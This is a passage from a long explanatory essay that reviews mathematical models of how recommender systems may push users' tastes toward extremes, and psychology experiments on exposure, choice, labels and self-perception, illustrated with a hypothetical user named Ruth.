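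In the two-genre model, the outcome depends on the size of such a penalty. Multiplying each genre's squared weight by one minus its share turns the formula back into *x*, as in the Pólya urn, so the split again depends on chance. Applying the same penalty twice gives both genres a 50% chance on every draw, however large the early lead.

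## Models of users who drift toward what they are shown

In the urn models, early chance events changed what a user watched, but her tastes could stay the same. Another family of models lets recommendations change her tastes too. Each model represents a user's tastes as one or more numbers and gives a rule for how those numbers change after a recommendation. Researchers call this change drift. Two of the best-known models predict that a weak preference will keep growing as long as the recommendations continue. Both predictions depend on an assumption about how people react to things they mildly like or dislike.

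### Interest that grows with every click

Jiang and colleagues represent a user's interest in an item, such as a video or a whole category, as a number that is positive if she likes it and negative if she doesn't. When she clicks on the item, her interest rises by a fixed amount, and when she sees it without clicking, her interest falls by the same amount. Her interest also determines how likely she is to click. The chance is 50% at an interest of 0, 73% at 1 and 27% at −1. Likes and dislikes therefore both tend to grow stronger as she keeps seeing the item.

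They call a user's interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. In the weak form, it eventually passes every limit but may come back. In the strong form, it goes to plus or minus infinity and doesn't return. They proved a theorem about each form for an item that the system keeps showing indefinitely.

Weak degeneracy occurs under mild conditions. Interest will eventually pass any limit if there is some level at or above which it can always rise further, and at or below which it can always fall further. The theorem also assumes that the chances of a rise or fall change without sudden jumps as interest changes. An interest that rose or fell on a fair coin toss would meet these conditions, although nothing reinforces it and it would keep returning to its starting point. Weak degeneracy is therefore poor evidence of a cascade.

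Strong degeneracy also requires that no step exceed some maximum size, and that interest at the extremes move outwards by at least some fixed amount on average. The click rule meets both conditions. At an interest of 3, for example, the user clicks 95% of the time, so her interest rises far more often than it falls.

Chance still matters near the start. Suppose each step is 0.01 and interest begins at 0.1, a slight liking that gives a 52.5% chance of a click. In roughly one run in six, early non-clicks will push interest below zero for good, and the dislike will keep growing. If interest begins at 0.3, this almost never happens.

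To see how much the recommender matters, Jiang and colleagues simulated 100 items and a user who saw five of them at each of 5,000 steps. They averaged 30 runs for each of five algorithms. From fastest drift to slowest, these were:

| Algorithm | How it picks the five items |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | Knows which items move interest most per click, and picks those |
| Oracle | Knows the user's current interests exactly, and picks the highest |
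| Thompson sampling | Makes a random guess at each item's click rate, in line with past clicks, and picks the highest guesses |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Estimates each item's click rate and adds a bonus for items it has rarely shown |
| Random | Picks any five |

Interests drifted even under random selection, but slowly. Each item appeared in about 250 of the 5,000 steps, and each appearance could change the user's interest in it by at most 0.01, so that interest could move by only about 2.5. Interest in an item that appeared at every step could move by 50. The rule for the user's reactions determined whether interests drifted, and the recommender controlled how fast.

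Adding a little noise to the Oracle's rankings made interests drift faster, because chance brought up items that moved interest more than the original top five did. Further noise slowed the drift again.

A growing catalogue was a better remedy, because a steady supply of new items lets a system limit how often it shows any one of them. Drift then levelled off under random selection, UCB and Thompson sampling, though not under the two oracles. This may not help Ruth if her interest is in cooking as a topic rather than in particular videos, since the system could still show her new cooking videos every day.

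The simulation's results also depend heavily on the rule for how clicks change a user's interest. As the paper describes it, the step sizes ranged from −0.01 to 0.01. When the step is negative, a click lowers interest, so high interest leads to clicks that reduce it, and it hovers around zero. The paper's statement that interest in every item goes to infinity can hold only for the half of the items with positive steps.

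An appendix to the paper makes the same point with a simpler rule, in which the next level of interest is (1 + *k*) times the current level, plus a constant *b*. If *b* is 0.2 and *k* is −0.1, interest settles at 2 from any starting point. If *k* is +0.1, any interest above −2 grows without limit.

### A recommender that learns while the user drifts

Kalimeris and colleagues objected that this model treats items as unrelated, so a reaction to one noodle video reveals nothing about the next. They also objected that it assumes the system recommends every item endlessly, without modelling how the system chooses. Their own model uses matrix factorization, a standard method that describes users and items with short lists of numbers. Each round has four steps:

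1. The system scores each item. It multiplies each of the item's features by the matching number in the user's profile and adds up the results. The score is *s* = *u* · *x*, where *u* is the profile and *x* the item's features.
2. It picks an item using softmax, as Ruth's app did, with a setting *β* that controls how strongly the system favours high scores.
3. The user responds. The system predicts a positive response with probability *σ*(*s*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*s*)), but the true probability is *σ*(*s*) + *γ* · *α* · *r*(*s*). Here *r* is the drift function, *γ* is the user's sensitivity (between 0 and 1), and *α* is a scaling factor that keeps the result between 0 and 1.
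4. The system updates the profile by gradient descent, which means adjusting it a little in the direction that reduces the error. On average, the profile moves by the learning rate times *x* times the gap between the true and predicted probabilities.

The drift function is

*r*(*z*) = *K* · *z* · *e*^(−*z*²), with *K* about 2.33

The user's drift is positive for positive scores and negative for negative ones. It peaks at a score of about 0.71 and then fades, because Kalimeris and colleagues assume that people with firm opinions change less.

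The simplest case has one item with a single feature equal to 1, so the score is just the user's recorded preference. With a sensitivity of 0.5, a learning rate of 1 and a starting preference of 0.1, the system predicts a 52.5% chance of a positive response. The drift function is 0.231 and the scaling factor is 0.475, so the true chance is 5.5 percentage points higher (0.5 × 0.475 × 0.231). The first update raises the preference to about 0.155, and the next raises it to 0.236. A starting preference of −0.1 falls to −0.155 and then −0.236, and only a preference that starts at exactly zero stays the same.

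The growth soon slows. The preference reaches about 1.3 after ten updates but only a little over 2.1 after a hundred, when the predicted chance of a positive response is about 90%. A much less sensitive user, with a sensitivity of 0.01, would take longer to reach that level. A weak preference would then grow by about 1.2% per showing and double in about 60 showings.

Kalimeris and colleagues proved that something similar happens with many items and features. A fixed point is a profile that updates leave unchanged. If the items vary in every feature direction, the only fixed point is a profile of all zeros, which describes a user with no preferences. This fixed point is unstable because every update increases the length (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of any other profile. If the features are also uncorrelated, every non-zero score keeps its sign and grows in size.

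The researchers then ran simulations with 15 features, using 100,000 artificial items as well as film ratings from MovieLens and song ratings from Yahoo. For the real data, they started from the 50 users with the most ratings in each set. Items separated into two groups, those the user became almost certain to like and those she became almost certain to reject. The system increasingly recommended items that resembled her initial profile, and did so faster when *β* was higher, while more sensitive users drifted faster.

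In another simulation, users initially leaned toward a rare type of item that made up between 0.1% and 1% of the catalogue. The system showed them more and more of it at every level of rarity, with similar but more common items leading to the rare ones.

The third step in the model ties what the user wants to what the system believes. Her true chance of responding is always the system's prediction plus a little extra in the same direction. If the kettle led Ruth's app to give cooking a score of 0.1, she would at once be slightly fonder of cooking than the app expected, whatever she had thought of it before. The model therefore has no room for a profile that says "cooking" while its owner is indifferent. It takes a change in wanting as its starting point and works out where that leads. (The paper's experiment on Facebook tested a remedy for repeated exposure, not the drift function.)

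### Exposure that strengthens likes and dislikes

Both models assume that seeing an item tends to strengthen whatever feeling the user already has about it. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern make this assumption too, under the name biased assimilation, but their users' preferences cannot grow without limit. They represent tastes as a direction, like a compass needle of fixed length that can only turn. After a user with preference *p* sees an item *q*, her new preference points in the direction of

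*p* + *η* (*p* · *q*) *q*

The product *p* · *q* is her affinity for the item. It runs from 1, when her taste matches the item exactly, to −1, when her taste is the exact opposite. The setting *η* controls how far her taste turns each time she is shown an item.

If the system repeatedly shows a user one item, her taste moves toward that item when her initial affinity for it is positive and toward the item's opposite when her initial affinity is negative. With *η* at 0.1, an affinity of 0.1 rises to about 0.7 after 24 showings and above 0.99 after 50. An affinity of −0.1 falls just as fast.

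To please such a user, the system only has to find one item she slightly likes and keep recommending it until she loves it. Her final ratings would therefore be nearly perfect even if that item was a poor match for her original taste. Dean and Morgenstern also describe a "mode collapse", in which people with somewhat different tastes all come to prefer the same item near their original tastes.

They then ask whether a system could leave a user's tastes roughly where they were. Showing only the item closest to her original taste fails, because she drifts all the way to that item. A random mix can work. If her taste lies halfway between two fairly similar kinds of video, showing each half the time pulls her about equally in both directions. Their proof requires that she become less sensitive over time to what she is shown, and that the catalogue contain items that balance each other. The system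 must also know her original taste or work it out from her reactions.

When preferences are modeled as vectors of fixed length, the recommender's choice of items determines where a user's preferences end up as well as how fast they drift, even though exposure still strengthens likes and dislikes. Jiang and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that the recommender controls only the speed.

In the more recent *When Algorithms Mirror Minds*, Tang, Huang and Sang (2025) keep the assumption and add ties between friends and a setting for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour what fits one's existing views. Positive feedback moves the user toward the item, and negative feedback moves her away. At an affinity of 0.1, the chance of positive feedback is 55% when the bias setting is 1 and 60% when it is 2. They conclude that recommendations inevitably become less varied and users more similar. But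 the proof that two users grow more alike applies only if both already lean strongly enough toward the same category, and it leaves out the ties between friends.

### Users who move toward whatever they see

A user might instead grow to like things she did not like at first. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) criticise earlier models of drift for having a limited basis in psychology and making implausible predictions. They formalise three alternatives, including mere exposure, in which people come to like what they see often. Each showing moves the user's preference a fixed fraction of the way toward the item. If the item sits at 1 and the fraction is a tenth, a preference of −0.1 becomes 0.01 after one showing and 0.109 after two. Kalimeris and colleagues' rule would strengthen the same mild dislike.

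Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, combine this kind of drift with a recommender that learns from ratings and selects items by softmax. They also let the user become less sensitive over time. Preferences in their model stay within the range of the available items and settle where they match the average of what the system shows. The system's estimate comes to match the user's preference, even though it is computed as if her preference never changed.

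How many resting points there are depends on how strongly the system favours high scores, a setting they call *a*. Suppose there are only two kinds of video, with features 1 and −1, and the user's preference is *y*. The softmax rule shows the first kind more often than the second by a margin of

(*e*^(*ay*) − *e*^(−*ay*)) / (*e*^(*ay*) + *e*^(−*ay*))

This margin is also the average feature of what she sees, so her preference stops changing when it equals the margin. When *a* is 1 or less, that happens only at zero. It also happens at about 0.66 and −0.66 when *a* is 1.2, and at about 0.96 and −0.96 when *a* is 2. In a three-item example from Lankireddy and colleagues, three users with different initial tastes all ended at the same point when *a* was 7, but at different points when it was 8.

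They also state that every resting point is stable, but the two-video case contradicts this. When *a* exceeds 1, a small push away from zero grows until the preference reaches one of the other two resting points. A user with no initial leaning could therefore end up firmly on either side by chance.

Below the threshold, the user's initial tastes don't affect where she ends up. Strong exploration prevents lock-in here, but it also replaces her original taste with the average of what the system shows, because her sensitivity to new recommendations falls slowly. If the *t*-th recommendation moves her preference by a fraction 1/(*t* + 1) of the distance to the item, only 1% of her original preference is left after 99 recommendations. If the fraction were 1/(*t* + 1)², about half would remain forever.

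In this model, only the recommender changes the user's taste. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) instead simulates users who pick from the recommender's list only some of the time and otherwise follow their own tastes. Outside viewing would make lock-in less likely in the two-video case. If half of what Ruth watches comes from elsewhere, and that half is split evenly between the two kinds, *a* must exceed 2 instead of 1 before her preference can settle on one side.

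### Users who get bored

Boredom gives a recommender a reason to vary what it shows. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) models a user who has a base level of enjoyment for every item. Her enjoyment falls each time she sees the item again and recovers while she sees other things. With one set of the paper's illustrative values and no random variation, an item gives 3 units of enjoyment the first time, then 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375 if the system keeps repeating it. If the system alternates between two such items, the enjoyment from each settles at 2 units.

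Liu and colleagues proved that when all items have the same base level and the same rate of boredom, the best plan is to cycle through all of them. A greedy system, which always picks the item the user would enjoy most at that moment, does this without any added rule in favour of diversity.

The greedy system may not vary what it shows when the user likes some items more than others. If repetition can never reduce her enjoyment of an item by more than 1 unit, and she likes one item over 1 unit more than any other, that item always ranks first and the system shows nothing else. Liu and colleagues give a similar example in which a break from the favourite would have increased her total enjoyment, because the favourite would have been fresher when it returned.

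The base levels never change in this model, so it describes temporary boredom, not a lasting change in taste. Curmei and colleagues' second rule, hedonic adaptation, also returns the user's reactions to a baseline. Under their third, operant conditioning, the user moves toward items that are better than she expected and away from items that are worse. A dull run of cooking videos could then put Ruth off cooking even if she liked it at first.

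### A similar loop with language models

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* models a loop between one language model and many people, who hold beliefs about a question with a true answer. The model learns the people's beliefs and repeats them back, and the people treat its answers as independent evidence, so they count their own opinions twice. If *N* − 1 people each give the model's belief a weight *λ*₂, and it gives each of theirs a weight *λ*₁, the group is certain to settle on a false belief when (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ exceeds 1. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough. The researchers also looked for signs of such a loop in WildChat, which contains 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of ChatGPT. On their main measure, the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages turned downward at all three model version changes they could test. Over the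 whole period, variety fell in GPT-4 conversations but rose in GPT-3.5 conversations. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after version changes, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage, since other events could have coincided with the changes. Their result concerns a population converging on shared beliefs, so it only indirectly supports the idea that a personal feed fixes one person's tastes.

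### Which rule describes people?

The proofs show that a recommender can turn a faint preference into an extreme one without anyone intending it. This requires only that the user tend to react slightly more strongly in the direction she already leans, and that nothing pull her back. But the proofs can't show that people have this tendency, because each model assumes how the user reacts.

Jiang and colleagues tested their theory on MovieLens data, in which earlier researchers had found signs of narrowing. The results were inconclusive because they depended on the proxy used for a user's interest. Curmei and colleagues propose rejecting rules that lead to implausible behaviour in simulations. For instance, they consider it unlikely that a real user would end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time. They say their own three rules also need testing against real data.

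The rules make different predictions about a simple case, in which a system keeps showing someone an item she mildly dislikes:

| Model | What happens to the mild dislike |
|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, with positive steps | It usually grows without limit, though early clicks can turn it into a liking |
| Kalimeris and colleagues | It grows, quickly at first and then very slowly |
| *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* | It grows until her taste is the opposite of the item |
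| Lankireddy and colleagues | It turns into a liking |
| Liu and colleagues | It deepens with repetition and returns to its original level after a break |

An experiment could test these predictions by measuring how much people like something before repeated exposure, just afterwards, and again after a break. Clicks alone could not show whether people were temporarily bored or had developed a lasting dislike.

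## How repeated choices become likings and self-descriptions

Psychologists have run experiments that bear on the drift models since the 1950s, mostly with music, pictures and household goods. They have found several ways in which seeing a thing, choosing it or hearing a claim about it can change how much a person likes it, or at least how much she reports liking it. Each would affect Ruth differently:

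| Mechanism | How it could affect Ruth | Where researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure | Cooking videos become familiar, and she enjoys them more | Laboratories, people's homes and the logs of a music service |
| Coherent arbitrariness | Her first response was an accident, but her later ones stay consistent with it | Classrooms and laboratories |
| Choice-induced preference change | She picks a cooking video over an equally good one about trains, and then likes cooking more | Laboratories |
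| Influence of predicted ratings | The app predicts that she will love a video, and she rates it higher | Experimental sessions with films, songs and jokes |
| Self-perception | She notices how much cooking she watches and decides that she is a foodie | Experiments with adverts and labels, and interviews with users |

Only the music logs and the interviews concern people using recommenders in everyday life.

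### Liking what is familiar

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne explained the mere exposure effect, in which repetition alone increases liking, as the result of two processes. Familiarity makes a thing more pleasant, mostly early on, while tedium builds up later and makes it less pleasant. Liking should therefore rise and then fall.

Madison and Schiölde (2017), in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, ran an experiment close to the one needed to test the drift models. They gave 15 adults CDs of 40 unfamiliar instrumental pieces, each about a minute long, and asked them to play all 40 once a day for about four weeks. Participants rated every piece at the first, tenth, nineteenth and twenty-eighth hearing. Average liking rose throughout, and the number of hearings explained an estimated 20% of the variation in liking (omega squared = 0.197). Four people's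 ratings dipped slightly towards the end, but none of the dips was statistically significant.

The pieces that participants liked least at first gained the most. That fits models in which exposure turns a mild dislike into a liking, such as Lankireddy and colleagues', better than models in which exposure deepens the dislike. But an unusually low first rating is often partly due to chance, so the next one would tend to be higher anyway. The experiment also had no comparison pieces that participants rated but didn't play between ratings. Some of the rise could therefore come from the rating sessions, or from participants wanting to feel that the 40 minutes a day they had given up were worthwhile.

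Many other experiments have found that liking eventually falls. *Discovery Dynamics* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2022) cites a meta-analysis of 81 articles in which liking typically rose and then fell with repeated exposure, although sounds were an exception. Madison and Schiölde think earlier music experiments found a fall because their conditions were artificial, such as using synthetic tones or playing the same clip many times in one sitting. An evening of scrolling may be more like one of those sittings than like hearing a clip once a day.

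Sguerra and colleagues looked for the same curve on a music streaming service. They took 124 tracks from seven newly released albums and selected the 125,000 users who had encountered at least one of these tracks 40 times within two months. They counted a play of at least 30 seconds as interest. The chance of playing a track rose until around the twelfth encounter and then declined. For classic rock albums, which most users probably knew already, it only declined.

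The rise was very small in the curve that they fitted to the data:

*y* = 0.7952 + 0.0048*x* − 0.0002*x*²

*x* is the number of encounters, and the probability of playing the track is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of *y*. This gives 79% at the second encounter, just under 80% at the twelfth and 75% at the fortieth. The researchers acknowledge that the curve fits imperfectly, and most of these users were fans who could hardly become keener. The data exclude anyone who tired of a track after five plays, because they never reached 40. The logs record whether people kept listening, which may differ from how much they liked the song.

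These findings concern repeated hearings of the same song. Ruth's app shows her a new cooking video each time, so familiarity would have to spread from particular videos to the whole subject. Madison and Schiölde offer suggestive evidence that it can, since their participants preferred pieces that resembled music they already listened to, and this prior familiarity predicted liking slightly better than the number of hearings did. But people also listen to more of what they like, so the causation could run either way.

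### First answers that later answers respect

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec argue in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003) that people often have no settled value for a thing until they have to make a decision about it. Chance can sway that first decision. Later decisions stay consistent with it, so the whole set looks as if it came from a fixed preference.

They tested this by showing 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. Each student first said whether she would buy each product for a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of her social security number. She then stated the most she would pay. The answers could lead to a real purchase, so students had a reason to be honest. Students with numbers above the median offered 57% to 107% more than those below it, depending on the product. For the keyboard, students with numbers in the top fifth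 offered $56 on average, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

Ariely and colleagues explain the pattern with a student whose number is 25. She knows only roughly that an ordinary bottle of wine is worth between $5 and $30 to her, so she could say either yes or no when asked if she would pay $25. If she says yes, a rarer wine must then be worth more than $25 to her for her answers to be consistent, so a nearly random first answer constrains the next one.

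In a second experiment, 132 people put a price on listening to an unpleasant noise. Some first considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Over the next nine trials, the first group asked for about 40 cents on average and the second for about 60. Across the experiments, experience with a product or a noise did not weaken the influence of the first number.

The original result may be larger than the true effect. Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects* quotes a later study by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis that re-examined the effect on common goods and found it very weak. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 effect sizes from experiments in which a number influences a later judgement. The average effect is large, about 0.8 standard deviations, but there are signs that it shrinks or disappears when the number is random or when people have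 incentives, and the social security experiment had both features.

Even at its original size, the effect would give only limited support to the idea of an identity cascade. More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, so the random numbers changed how much they would pay but barely changed the order of their preferences. For Ruth to come to prefer cooking to pottery, the order of her preferences has to change. The effect also depends on a person making a decision and remembering it. Ruth was watching a kettle for those forty seconds, and if she never thought of them as a decision, she has no earlier decision to stay consistent with.

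### Liking what one has chosen

Choosing between two similar things can change how a person ranks them. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked women students to rate eight household products, such as a toaster and a radio. Each woman then chose one of two products, received it as a gift and rated all eight again. The chosen product's rating tended to rise and the rejected one's to fall, especially when she had rated the two almost equally. Psychologists repeated this "free-choice" experiment in many forms over the next fifty years and usually took the wider gap between the two ratings as proof that choosing changes preferences.

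In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the method would produce a widening gap even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose everyone in a group rates two posters at 5 out of 10, but these ratings are rough. Half the group actually likes the first poster slightly more, at 5.5 against 4.5, and the other half has the opposite preference. Each person chooses the poster they prefer. If the second ratings are accurate on average, the chosen posters will average 5.5 and the rejected ones 4.5. The gap grows from 0 to 1 only because the choices revealed a difference that the first ratings didn't capture.

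Chen and Risen also had people rate a set of items twice before choosing between any of them. The gap in ratings between the items people later chose and those they later rejected still widened from the first rating to the second. The choice could not have caused this, because it came after both ratings.

Researchers answered the objection in two ways. Some used Chen and Risen's reversed order as a control and counted only the extra widening that appeared when the choice came between the two ratings. Others made the choice uninformative. Tali Sharot and colleagues (2010) had people choose between pairs of holiday destinations without seeing which was which, then told them what they had picked. People rated a destination more highly after apparently choosing it, but not after a computer made the choice for them.

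A 2021 meta-analysis by Hadar Enisman and colleagues pooled 43 studies without the flaw that undermined the earlier experiments. It found that a single choice does change preferences, by about 0.4 standard deviations, which is a moderate effect.

The result with the computer matters for recommenders because in a swipe feed, software makes most of the selection and the user decides only whether to stay. If the effect depends on feeling that one has chosen, it should affect Ruth more when she searches for a recipe or taps one thumbnail out of ten than when the next video starts on its own. An app that plays her cooking videos one after another all evening could therefore produce less of this kind of change than a menu would.

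### Believing that one chose it

Sometimes people need only believe that they made a choice to come up with reasons for it. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographed faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials the researchers used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. Many gave reasons for preferring the face they had just turned down, sometimes naming features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

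Johansson and colleagues later asked people to choose from the same pairs of faces a second time. After a swap, people became more likely to pick the face they had originally rejected. The choice-blindness experiments therefore link a false record of what someone wanted to what they want next, and an identity cascade depends on that link. But the participants were comparing strangers' faces, which they had no history with and little reason to care about.

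There is a rough counterpart on real platforms, where Google and Facebook let people see the interests their advertising systems have inferred about them. *Adding Insult to Algorithm* (Petro, 2020) describes two interview studies of people looking at these lists. In the first, by Hautea and colleagues, people often assumed that a surprising entry reflected something they had done online, even when they couldn't remember doing it. In the second, by Eslami and colleagues, many participants who found incorrect interests tried to justify them instead of concluding that the system was wrong.

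If Ruth saw "cooking" on such a list, she might likewise think of the soup she made last winter. The two studies show that people will explain a mistaken profile, but unlike the experiments with faces, neither tested whether people then wanted different things.

### When the app predicts what you will like

Some recommenders show people a prediction of how much they will like an item. In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues review experiments, many of them their own, on how these predictions affect the ratings people give afterwards. A participant might see a predicted rating for a television programme, watch the programme and then rate it from one to five stars. The researchers had raised or lowered some of the predictions. When they moved a prediction by one star, the participant's own rating moved about 0.35 stars in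 the same direction on average. They found the same pattern with films, songs and jokes, and in some experiments the predictions they altered came from a real recommender.

The system then learns from ratings it has influenced. On its own, though, an influence of this size would let an error shrink over time. Suppose the app overestimates by one star how much Ruth enjoys cooking programmes, and then treats her ratings as accurate. Her first rating is 0.35 stars too high, so the next prediction is too. Her next rating is about 0.12 stars too high, and the one after that about 0.04. The error would grow only if a one-star error in the prediction moved her rating by more than one star.

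The influence does make a bad prediction look more accurate than it is. The app's prediction was initially too high by a full star, but Ruth's first rating is only 0.65 stars below it. Measuring the error by that gap would underestimate it by about a third.

### Did the liking change, or only the rating?

A person who sees "4.5 stars" and then rates the programme 4 may have enjoyed it more because of the number. Alternatively, the number may not have changed her enjoyment, and she may have used it only as a guide to what a 4 means.

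Adomavicius and colleagues have some evidence that predicted ratings affect more than how people use the rating scale. In one set of experiments, participants stated how much they would pay, from 0 to 99 cents, for songs they could actually buy. Raising a song's predicted rating by one star raised that price by almost 20%, even when participants had to listen to a sample first. Because they answered in cents, they were not simply copying the star rating.

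Other results suggest that the predicted ratings changed what people reported rather than how much they enjoyed the songs. The influence was stronger when the prediction and the answer used the same format, and weaker when the prediction appeared as a graphic. More importantly, it disappeared when people saw a list of their top recommendations without predicted ratings. If a recommendation alone made people enjoy a song more, that list should have had some effect. Willingness to pay also doesn't measure liking alone, since Ariely and colleagues shifted it using digits from people's social security numbers.

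A more direct test would be to bring participants back later and let them choose freely without showing them predictions. Adomavicius and colleagues write that there has been little research on whether the influence persists even one day later. Ruth's app also shows no predicted ratings, so its closest counterpart in these experiments is the unrated list, which had no detectable effect on how people judged the items.

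### Learning who one is from what one does

An identity cascade may change how a person describes herself as well as what she likes. Self-perception theory, which the psychologist Daryl Bem developed in the 1960s and early 1970s, offers an explanation. Bem proposed that people work out their own attitudes partly as an outside observer would, from what they do and the circumstances in which they do it. They do this most when their feelings are weak or unclear. In one of his examples, a man who is asked whether he likes brown bread concludes that he must because he is always eating it.

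The circumstances matter as much as the behaviour. Someone who knows she acted for an outside reason learns little about herself from the act. Ruth knows about the kettle, so on the first evening she should conclude nothing from the noodle video. Six months later, she may know only that she watches a lot of cooking videos. The app's selection is also an outside reason for that, but she can't see what it left out, so she may attribute too much of her viewing to her own taste.

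Other people's labels can have a similar effect. The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too* describes a classic experiment in which people who had just given to charity were more likely to give again if someone had called them "charitable". Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, asked whether an online advert could label people implicitly.

Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes the main design, in which 188 students browsed the web for ten minutes and then saw the same advert for an invented restaurant that promised sophisticated American classics. Some were told they saw the advert because of their browsing, others were told it was because of characteristics such as their age and gender, and a third group received no explanation. Students in the browsing group were more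 likely to think the advert implied that they had sophisticated tastes in food. They were also more likely to say they would buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. Students told it was because of characteristics such as age and gender were no keener to buy than those who received no explanation.

Another of the experiments gives stronger evidence that people believe what an advert implies about them, rather than just recognising it. After seeing an advert for an environmentally friendly product, people who thought it reflected their online behaviour saw themselves as "greener" and were more likely than others to donate to an environmental cause. The donations suggest that the implied label affected more than their wish to buy the product.

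The label had to be plausible to have an effect. Adverts for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in outdoor activities. So these experiments support the idea that a label can strengthen a weak interest, but count against it creating one from an accidental choice. Ruth, who eats dinner every day and cooks now and then, could probably accept the label "interested in food", but one based on a stray video about motorcycle repair would be less likely to affect her.

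### Recent experiments with algorithmic labels

Later experiments suggest that the source of the label matters. *Algorithm‐Generated Identity Labeling Promotes Identity‐Consistent Product Preferences* (2025) reports three studies comparing identity labels from algorithms with labels from humans. People showed a stronger preference for products that matched the label when it came from an algorithm. The paper's explanation is that they expected the algorithm's predictions to be more accurate and identified more strongly with the result. People might trust a topic list like Instagram's in the same way, but preferring a matching product is a smaller effect than a lasting change in self-image.

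Flattering labels are also easy to accept, and Petro tested whether unflattering ones work too. She divided 120 people among five groups. Four groups saw adverts that were either personalised or not and either favourable or unfavourable, and the fifth saw none. She found some support for her prediction that unfavourable personalised adverts temporarily change how people see themselves. She expected this because such adverts remind people that others may be observing them, but her measurements did not support that explanation. With about 24 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed small effects or produced one by chance.

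Petro also describes research by French (2018), in which career recommendations based on women's Facebook histories influenced how the women saw themselves. This is closer to Ruth's case because the recommendations drew on years of ordinary activity rather than a task the researcher had just set.

Identity also involves what people are willing to talk about. In *The Effect of Personalized Content in Media Entertainment on Engagement*, Lee and Johar (2025) ran eleven experiments with music and short videos. They compared how much people wanted to discuss the subject as a whole after consuming content that seemed tailored to their tastes, other content, or none. After personalised content, people who identified weakly with music, for example, became more inclined to discuss it, while those who identified strongly with it became less inclined.

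Lee and Johar's explanation is that personalised content makes people enjoy a subject more but also makes them less confident in their knowledge of it, because they feel the system has done the exploring for them. Enjoyment matters more to casual fans, and a reputation for expertise matters more to devoted ones.

For someone with a weak interest, this matches the first step of an identity cascade. Ruth enjoys her cooking feed and starts to talk about food at work, where a colleague calls her the office foodie. But the process would slow down once she cared about being a foodie, because she might realise that she had never found a recipe on her own. If the effect on intentions carries over to what people do, personalised content would move weak and strong fans towards the middle instead of pushing everyone to an extreme.

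### What users say about their own feeds

None of these experiments tracked people's self-image over months of using a personalised feed. Interviews cover that longer period, but they can't isolate the feed's effects. Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022), in *The Algorithmic Crystal*, interviewed 24 students in California who used TikTok. Most believed that the app had learned who they were from their behaviour, and some thought it could show them their true selves. One woman of Mexican descent, who had found it hard to learn Spanish, described her feed filling with videos by people in the same position. She discovered that there were many of them and that they called themselves "no sabo" kids.

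Her case shows how a feed can supply a self-description. It gave her a word for an experience she already had and a group that used the word. Whether such a discovery is good for a person is a separate question from whether the feed caused it.

Some participants noticed recommendations that catered to habits they considered unhealthy, such as snacking, and felt a tension between what they watched and the kind of person they wanted to be. They thought the feed described them accurately and treated it as a reason to change. Self-perception theory explains how they drew this conclusion about themselves, but a cascade also requires them to accept being that kind of person and keep making the same choices.

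Other participants tried to change their feeds. One white participant noticed that she was seeing mostly white creators and began deliberately liking videos by Black creators. Her self-description shaped the app's profile of her, which is the reverse of an identity cascade. Participants generally wanted the app to reflect their many interests and keep up as those interests changed.

In interviews that one of the researchers describes in The Conversation, teenagers aged 13 to 17 mostly saw their feeds as confirming who they were. They considered the feeds accurate and liked what they saw. When a video didn't fit, they put it down to a glitch or an accidental tap and scrolled past. They said that the feed neither made them more reflective nor challenged their sense of identity.

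Dismissing videos that don't fit would protect a person from the kind of error that started Ruth's profile, but not from a gradual exaggeration of something true, because each video would seem to fit. The article questions the teenagers' confidence for a different reason, citing research on young people's vulnerability to distorted self-image online. Interviews are poorly suited to resolving this disagreement because people can report only the influences they notice. Participants in the choice-blindness experiments gave fluent explanations for choices they had never made.

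Adults also have mixed reactions. *An algorithmic event* examines how people respond to Spotify Wrapped, a yearly summary of a listener's habits that many users share with friends. Participants enjoyed recognising themselves in the summary, but they criticised the data collection and found its picture of them limited.

Showing people where such a portrait came from can help them judge it. *Algorithmic Mirror* (Kondo and Zhao, 2025) presents a tool that turns a person's YouTube history into a map of topics and separates videos the person sought out from those the platform pushed. The study with 14 adults was meant to guide the design, so it did not measure whether anyone's self-image changed. But the map would show Ruth how much of her cooking habit began with her, which is the information she needs according to self-perception theory.

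Lee and colleagues also interviewed a student whose interests had changed while her profile had not. She had gone through what she called a huge Disney phase at about sixteen, and years of liking other things had not cleared Disney from her Instagram Explore page. She said she was sick of it. By her account, seeing more Disney did not revive her interest, and she used the page less and less.

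## What a local preference maximum is

A local preference maximum is a set of tastes and recommendations that no small change improves, although a very different set would be better by a stated standard. In mathematics, a local maximum is a point higher than everything near it, like the top of a foothill beside a mountain. The student who was sick of Disney could tell that her feed no longer suited her. Someone at a local preference maximum might enjoy her feed and still be missing something she would like far more, because every small step towards it makes the feed slightly less enjoyable.

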